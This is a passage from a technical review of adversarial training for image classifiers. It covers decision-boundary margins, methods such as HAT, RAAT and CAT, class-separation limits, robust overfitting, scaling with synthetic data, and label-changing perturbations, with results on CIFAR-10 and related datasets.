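DyART and GAIRAT both prioritize images near the boundary, so their different results suggest that the measure of closeness matters. Xu and colleagues argue that GAIRAT's step count often gives a wrong estimate of an image's robustness, and that a larger logit margin doesn't always mean a larger distance. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that logit margin predicted distance poorly in their DyART network and in one of their MMA networks. However, DyART also changes the loss and the point at which it applies, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the closeness measure.

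### When the boundary moves too far

Adversarial training can also push the boundary farther from an image than the budget requires. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are 30/255 apart along some direction in pixel space. At a budget of 8/255, any boundary between 8/255 and 22/255 from the cat gives both images enough margin. If training pushes the boundary out to 25/255, the dog is only 5/255 from it, which is within the budget. If the boundary reaches 31/255, the network labels the dog as a cat even without an attack.

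Excess margin around one image can therefore cause a boundary error or natural error on another. The standard objective does not directly penalise this excess. It trains the model to classify correctly inside the ε-ball, and the loss keeps falling slightly as the correct class gains probability there, even when the decision boundary is already outside the ball.

*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) argues that this excess margin lowers clean accuracy. Its method, HAT, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness* also describes, adds a penalty based on helper examples to the TRADES loss. HAT makes a helper example by doubling the adversarial perturbation of an image. It labels the helper with the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts for an adversarial example made from the same image to fool that network.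 The network being trained thus learns to keep the original class at a distance of ε from the image but to switch to the helper's class by 2ε, which keeps the boundary between those distances.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list HAT at 59.19% clean and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy. Their own run of TRADES reached 55.39% and 24.51%. HAT's natural error is 3.80 points lower, but its boundary error is 4.56 points higher (35.44 against 30.88). The exact differences are uncertain because the results come from different papers. The results fit the idea that excess distance from the boundary lowers clean accuracy, but they don't show that removing the excess moves the boundary farther from vulnerable images.

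Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, attribute the excess to using the same budget for every image. When they trained networks at increasing budgets, robust accuracy rose by less each time, while clean accuracy kept falling. They suggest that at large budgets, the attacked versions of images near the boundary land among unaltered images of another class, so training has to separate inputs that are mixed together.

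Their method sets the budget according to an image's distance from the boundary of a network trained at 8/255, as estimated by DeepFool. (CAT also customises the budget.) After ranking the correctly classified training images by distance, it assigns budgets as follows:

| Images | Budget | Example, with distances spread evenly from 0 to 20/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | zero | 0 |
| Nearest 40% | largest distance in the group | 8/255 |
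| Next 30% | average distance in the group | 11/255 |
| Farthest 30% | smallest distance in the group | 14/255 |

In this example, the images nearest the boundary keep the usual budget and the others get larger ones. An image only 1/255 from the boundary would still face an attack of 8/255, so the rule attacks the nearest images much more strongly than MMA does. It mainly keeps the budgets of the farthest images below their full distance from the boundary.

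Liang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy with competitive robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But their method also adds a margin term to the loss and trains the network to match the logits of a teacher trained at 6/255. A teacher with a smaller budget should raise clean accuracy by itself, so the customised budgets could contribute little to the gain. DeepFool also tends to overestimate distances, as discussed earlier, which is a problem here because the distances set the budgets.

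### Weaker attacks on the nearest images

Wang and colleagues tested the treatment of images near the decision boundary more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 100 epochs at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed as MMA does. They then labeled a correctly classified training image a boundary sample if an attack could make the model misclassify it with a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, and a non-boundary sample otherwise.

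In further training runs, they reduced the perturbation for one group at a time, either to 0.8/255 or to zero:

| Group with weaker perturbations | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary samples | almost unchanged | higher with a suitable perturbation |
| Non-boundary samples | much lower | not the focus of the comparison |

Reducing the attack on the nearest images to a tenth of its strength did not make the network less robust, although it should have if those images were failing for lack of training. Full-strength attacks on them seem to lower clean accuracy and add almost nothing to robustness, while the experiment found full-strength attacks on the non-boundary group to be vital. Both findings are a problem for GAIRAT, which gives the most weight to images that flip within a few steps and reduces the weight of images that survive.

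How far this extends to other vulnerable images depends on the size of the group. Most images that fail at 8/255 have a radius above 0.8/255, so they count as non-boundary samples here. Wang and Liu measured a boundary error of 36.18 points for a ResNet-18. If the radii of the test images behind that error were spread evenly between zero and 8/255, only roughly 3.6% of all test images would be within 0.8/255 of the boundary. Treating so few images differently may have little effect on the total boundary error, whatever their role in training.

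A useful control would weaken the attack on the same number of randomly chosen images. If robust accuracy stayed the same there too, the result would reflect the size of the group and not its closeness to the boundary. It would also be useful to split the non-boundary group at a radius of 8/255, since the loss of robustness could come from the images below or above it.

Even a reduced perturbation of 0.8/255 is, by definition, large enough to flip every boundary sample, so the network still trains on inputs just across the boundary, and this training pushes the boundary outward. The run with no perturbation removes that push, so its unchanged robustness is stronger evidence that these images don't need adversarial training.

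The experiment doesn't clearly favour over-learning either. If too much pressure for a constant output were keeping the boundary close to these images, weaker perturbations should reduce that pressure and let the images' radii grow. Robust accuracy at 8/255 showed no sign of this, but a radius could grow from 0.5/255 to 5/255 without affecting that accuracy, so testing the explanation would require measuring the radii.

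Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call misalignment. In their view, fully perturbed boundary samples contain no pattern the network can learn and apply to new images. These samples act as noise, which complicates the boundary and lets small input changes alter the network's internal representation too much. Their proposed target, Robust Alignment, resembles RPAT's but applies to the output of every layer, as long as the predicted label stays the same.

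The full method, RAAT, combines weaker perturbations for boundary samples with a second penalty. For this, it makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both and mixes the results. The network's prediction for the mixture should match the same mixture of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. The table compares RAAT with PGD training at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) |
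|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 | 36.18 → 35.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 | 36.53 → 35.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56 → 58.53 | 25.02 → 25.65 | 31.54 → 32.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 → 59.89 | 27.27 → 27.81 | 32.68 → 32.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32 → 46.77 | 17.07 → 17.88 | 29.25 → 28.89 |
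| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79 → 49.32 | 20.00 → 21.30 | 27.79 → 28.02 |

AutoAttack accuracy rises in all six comparisons, by 0.54 to 1.30 points, and boundary error falls in four. Consistency-AT, which has a similar penalty but keeps the full perturbation for every image, gets most of the gain with the smaller network. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reaches 47.72%, which is 0.22 points below RAAT, a gap about as large as the spread between runs. Wang and colleagues report that weaker perturbations and the mixing penalty each help when used alone, but the close result for Consistency-AT suggests that much of RAAT's robustness could come from the mixing penalty.

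### What a change in accuracy can prove

Clean and robust accuracy show how many test images are misclassified, vulnerable or robust, but not which images moved between these groups. Suppose a network misclassifies 17 of 100 images, leaves 36 vulnerable and is robust on 47. A new training method raises clean accuracy from 83% to 86%, with robust accuracy still at 47%. At least two things could have happened:

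- Three misclassified images became correct but vulnerable, and nothing else changed.
- Three misclassified images became robust, while three robust images became vulnerable.

Boundary error rises from 36 to 39 points in both cases. In the first, the boundary hasn't come within the budget of any image that used to be robust, while in the second it has come within the budget of three such images. HAT's higher boundary error on CIFAR-100 could be due to either change or a mixture of both. Comparing the two networks' predictions on each image, with and without an attack, would be enough to show which.

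Even a real improvement in the boundary may have several explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict between clean and robust accuracy to misalignment, and Liang and colleagues attribute it to excess margin. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2025) points to two other problems in methods that penalise changes in the output. The gradient that makes the output constant can conflict with the gradient that makes it correct, and a network has trouble handling a mixture of clean and attacked images because their distributions are so different. Weaker perturbations on boundary samples would ease all of these problems, so higher clean accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

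GAIRAT's failure is hard to interpret because the method gives hard images more weight but also nearly removes the robust images from training and leaves the logits very small. To test whether hard images need more training, one could keep the full weight on every other image and give one network extra training on the hard images and another the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen images. Comparing the hard images' robust radii in the two networks, with an attack that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, would show whether the extra training on hard images had moved the boundary away from them.

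## Whether the data allow a better boundary

Training methods that try to move the boundary outwards can only work if a better boundary exists. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog were less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls would overlap. An attacker could then turn both images into the same input, and no classifier could label that input correctly for both. If many images were this close, no training method could remove the boundary error.

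### Distances between the classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images from different classes come to each other in four datasets. The distances below are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair of training images from different classes | Closest test image and training image from different classes |
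|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(SVHN and Restricted ImageNet also contain a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, which Yang and colleagues set aside.)

In CIFAR-10, the closest pair is 54/255 apart, more than three times the 16/255 that two ε-balls need. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart, by constructing one. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all images of class $i$. The classifier gives each class the score

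$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

and predicts the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps:

1. An image of class $y$ is at distance zero from its own class, so $f_y(x)=0$. Every other class is at least $2r$ away, so its score is at least 2.
2. Moving the image by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most the same amount. A perturbation smaller than $r$ therefore changes every score by less than 1.
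3. After the perturbation, the correct class's score is still below 1 and all the others are above 1, so the prediction holds.

For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 27/255, so there is a boundary that stays outside every ε-ball. There is one for the test images too, unless two test images from different classes are much closer together than the pairs in the table. According to work that Yang and colleagues cite, the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard datasets is zero at the usual budgets.

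### Why existence does not make it learnable

The proof assumes that the classifier is built from every image of every class, including those outside the training set. If it is built from only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. A new photograph of a cat may be 60/255 from the closest training image of a dog but 90/255 from the closest one of a cat, and the classifier would then label it a dog.

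Separation also doesn't imply that the labels follow a pattern. If someone randomly labeled images that were all far apart, the classes would be well separated and the theorem would guarantee a perfectly robust classifier for those images, but no training method could predict the labels of new ones.

Whether training finds a robust boundary therefore depends on how the data are structured and, as the Gaussian model showed, on how many examples there are. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses a favourable case. It uses artificial images made of patches, a few of which contain a strong feature of the class, like a cat's ears, while many contain a weak one, like the texture of its fur. The attacker's budget is large enough to replace the weak features with those of another class but far too small to remove the strong ones. Ordinary training of a small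 convolutional network mostly learns the weak features because they are more numerous. Adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the strong ones, which makes the network more robust. Photographs may not divide so clearly into strong and weak features, and a feature that a small perturbation can't remove may still be hard to learn from 50,000 examples.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks can fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new images if the classes are well separated, the data are good and the perturbation budget is suitable. They also conclude that some gap between robustness on training images and on new ones is inevitable. Their proof again shows that such networks exist, not that gradient descent finds them.

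### A tighter limit on the budget

Half the distance between the closest images may overstate how much room there is. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, also consider blends of images. For each image, they take its nearest neighbours from another class, as many as the image has pixel values, and find the weighted average of those neighbours that is closest to the image. $R^*$ is the smallest distance in the dataset between an image and its closest weighted average. The table gives their results in the ℓ2 norm.

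| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, $R^*$ is less than half the budget that the distance between classes suggests. Most of the closest blends that Kienitz and colleagues examined for CIFAR-10 were very blurred versions of the original with no recognisable object. Adversarial training with a budget above $R^*$ can therefore give a definite label to such an image, which is a form of label noise. They report that budgets above $R^*$ reduce robustness and accuracy, and they treat $R^*$ as the largest feasible budget.

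At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, CIFAR-10 is still just within this limit. SVHN is not, but the problem affects few of its images. If we pair each image with every other class, only 0.4% of the pairs have a blend within even 0.788.

A budget below $R^*$ can still make the boundary harder to learn. A flat boundary can stay 0.5 away from both an image and all its neighbours in another class only if the image is at least 1.0 from the closest blend of those neighbours. For at least one CIFAR-10 image that distance is only 0.578, so the boundary has to bend. A bent boundary may take more data to learn, but this result doesn't show how many of the images that fail need one. It also doesn't apply directly to the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because that norm allows different changes.

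### Robust on training images, vulnerable on new ones

Adversarial training finds a boundary that stays outside the perturbation balls around most training images. Yang and colleagues report their networks' robust accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD and the gap between training and test images, which together give the robust accuracy on training images. The figures for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, come from *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) and are for CIFAR-10 at a smaller budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

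| Dataset and training | Budget in the test | Robust accuracy, training images (%) | Robust accuracy, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.031 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 91.2 | 48.6 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 0.031 | 79.9 | 54.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.005 | 90.5 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 trained at 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.96 | 69.8 |
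| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 trained at 0.03 | 0.01 | 99.2 | 66.0 |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labels 99.8% of the unaltered training images correctly, so its boundary error on them is about 6 points. Its boundary error on test images is 40 points. Most of the error on test images therefore can't come from an inability to fit attacked images. PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, but to explain a gap this large, it would have to have missed far more on the training images than on the test images.

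A boundary can stay outside the perturbation ball around every training image and still pass through the ball around a test image. Suppose a training image of a cat and one of a dog are 100/255 apart along one direction in pixel space. Two test images lie between them, a cat 40/255 from the training cat and a dog 60/255 from it. These distances are consistent with those Yang and colleagues measured.

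- Any boundary between 8/255 and 92/255 from the training cat clears both training balls.
- Only a boundary between 48/255 and 52/255 also clears both test balls.
- A boundary at 44/255 labels all four images correctly but leaves the test cat only 4/255 away, so an attack on it succeeds.

Training on the two images barely favors 50/255 over 44/255. Adding training images in the gap would favor 50/255 more strongly.

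Training with a larger perturbation budget does not necessarily improve robustness. When Cheng and colleagues tripled the training budget, robust accuracy on test images at a budget of 0.01 fell by nearly four points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires a training budget above the evaluation budget, but it also requires training images close to every possible input, and CIFAR-10 probably has far too few for that.

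### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting widens the gap in robust error between training and test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks well past the point where most studies stop. On CIFAR-10, robust error on test images was lowest shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then rose while robust error on training images kept falling.

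The table compares results at the epoch with the lowest robust test error to those at the end of training, under PGD at 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). Boundary error is again robust error minus natural error.

| Dataset | Robust error (%) | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 | 28.8 → 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 | 29.3 → 38.0 |
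| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 | 25.7 → 35.0 |

On the three smaller datasets, natural error fell slightly, so the whole increase is boundary error. The network got better at labelling unaltered test images while its boundary moved within the budget of more of them. (On ImageNet both kinds of error rose, but the results varied a lot from epoch to epoch.)

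Stopping training early avoids the later rise in robust test error. With 1,000 training images held back to choose the stopping point, a PreActResNet-18 had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at its best epoch. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, blanking out part of each image, and training on mixtures of two images, but none clearly beat early stopping. Doubling the network's width reduced the lowest robust error from 43.2% to 41.8%, but it didn't prevent the later rise.

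Robust overfitting explains only part of the boundary error. Even at its best epoch, the CIFAR-10 network had a boundary error of 29.3 points, and overfitting added another 8.7.

### Hard images and steep slopes

Some training images may contribute more than others to the overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) ranks training images by their average loss during training and argues that fitting the hardest ones makes overfitting worse.

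Their theorem covers two classes with labels −1 and +1, where the input does not fully determine the label. Once the squared loss on the attacked training images is small enough, the network's Lipschitz constant must exceed a bound that rises as the loss falls, the labels become less predictable, and the budget grows.

Suppose two training images labelled −1 and +1 are 20/255 apart, and a network fits both exactly. Its output has to change by 2 over that distance, an average slope of 0.1 per 1/255. If the network also fits every perturbation of up to 8/255, its output has to stay constant within 8/255 of each image. That leaves only 4/255 for the same change, so the average slope there is 0.5 per 1/255.

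The output is then flat around the training images and steep between them. A test image in the steep part would fail because its output changes too much, as the first account of boundary error holds, even though the network is very stable on its training images. Wang and Liu's measurements suggest that this isn't the typical case, although they included images that the network misclassified before the attack. The steepest place may also be far from any test image. Comparing margins and slopes at the same test images before and after robust overfitting, on a common logit scale, would show which one changes.

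The distances between classes also affect whether this theorem applies. If the classes are fully separated, the image determines the label, and the theorem doesn't apply. It becomes relevant if the dataset contains wrong labels or images that could belong to either class.

Liu and colleagues also observe that methods which reduce overfitting tend to de-emphasise hard images by using weaker perturbations, softer labels or lower weights. Methods that emphasise hard images don't produce real robustness, they observe, which is consistent with the poor AutoAttack results of GAIRAT and MAIL.

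Customised adversarial training (CAT) is one of the methods that give hard images smaller perturbation budgets. Every training image starts with a budget of zero. Each time the image comes up, CAT attacks it with a slightly larger budget, which the image keeps only if the attack fails. CAT also softens the target label in proportion to the budget, since an image close to the boundary shouldn't get a probability of 100% for one class.

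Cheng and colleagues report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 73% under PGD and 71% under an attack on the logits. Earlier methods reached at most 58.6% and 56.8%, respectively. The 73% and 71% figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results. Cheng and colleagues note that networks trained with softened labels tend to do better under PGD than under the logit attack, so the gain may be partly due to a weak evaluation.

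### What extra data changed

Adding training examples moves the boundary outwards, as expected if too few examples had left it in the wrong place. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images from another collection, with labels from an ordinary classifier. The PreActResNet-18's lowest robust test error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, and its boundary error fell from 28.5 to 23.0 points. Adding data was the only technique they tried that clearly improved on early stopping.

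Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, relied much more heavily on synthetic images. Their largest network, which leads the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, was trained on 500 million samples and has a boundary error of 20 points. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% AutoAttack accuracy, a boundary error of about 21.6 points.

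These networks are also larger than the ones Rice and colleagues used, so data alone can't claim all the credit. To separate the effects, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality and fitted the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where $L$ is the adversarial loss on test images, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. $E'$ stays however large both become, although better synthetic images reduce it. The best results come from increasing $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

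Even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the study's largest network needed. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and the result applies only to one family of networks and one training method. But it suggests that more data and larger networks would not remove all of the remaining boundary error.

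Better use of the same data also helps. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.8% on training images but rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on test images. With ordinary adversarial training, dropout made almost no difference to robust test accuracy.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

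So far we have assumed that a perturbed image keeps its original label. If the perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still classifies the image as a 3 is wrong, but robust accuracy counts it as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. To make them, they took an MNIST digit, searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like that image while staying within the budget. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label. In some trials, a person made the changes by hand.

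| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic changes that succeeded (%) | Manual changes that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

A network with a certificate that covers 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4 agreed with people on only 60% of the automatic examples and 12% of the manual ones. The guarantee forces the network to be wrong on these images.

The closest MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so at a budget of 0.4 the allowed perturbations of the two images overlap, and no model can be robust on both. At 0.3 they don't overlap, yet people still gave a new label to about a fifth of the automatically generated examples. The distance between existing images therefore overstates how far one can perturb them without changing their true class, because an input halfway to a 5 may already look like a 5.

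With an ordinary norm, a small budget leaves out many harmless changes, and a large one includes changes that alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

This problem should be less severe for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, which is about 15% of the distance between the dataset's closest classes. For MNIST, a budget of 0.3 is about 41% of the corresponding distance.

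### How many failures people share

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often the problem arises on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack made their best network fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three researchers then labelled the originals.

On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they would have been right on all the images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit that the scaling formula predicts, but the agreement could be a coincidence. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that roughly 300 to 400 of their approximately 950 errors would have occurred without any attack. A ceiling of 90% therefore partly reflects how hard it is to recognise objects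 in 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

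The invalid images make up about 28% of the network's failures, but their share of the boundary error is less certain. The network misclassifies 632 test images without any attack. The other 1,997 failures, which make up the boundary error, occur only under attack. The invalid share of these would be 5% (95 images) if all 632 natural errors were among the invalid images, and 36% if none were. The true share is probably nearer the top of this range, because an image that the network already misclassifies does not have to be changed to produce an error.

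The share is probably lower for weaker networks. AutoAttack makes Wang and Liu's ResNet-18 mislabel 3,618 images that it otherwise labels correctly. If 727 of those attacked images were also invalid, they would make up 20%. The actual number may be smaller, because earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that perturbations made for robust networks fool people more easily.

Even an invalid image doesn't prove that the budget is at fault, because AutoAttack returned only one perturbation per image, and another in the same ε-ball might fool the network while leaving the object easy to recognise. A fairer test would search for such perturbations on the 727 images and count an image as infeasible only if it found none. The panel was only three people from one research team, though, and others might find more of the images unreadable.

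The boundary error counts images that the best network labels correctly until an attack flips them. Even if all 727 invalid images were among these, 1,270 others would remain that still show their original class by the study's rule. Ambiguous images therefore can't explain 12.7 points of the boundary error.
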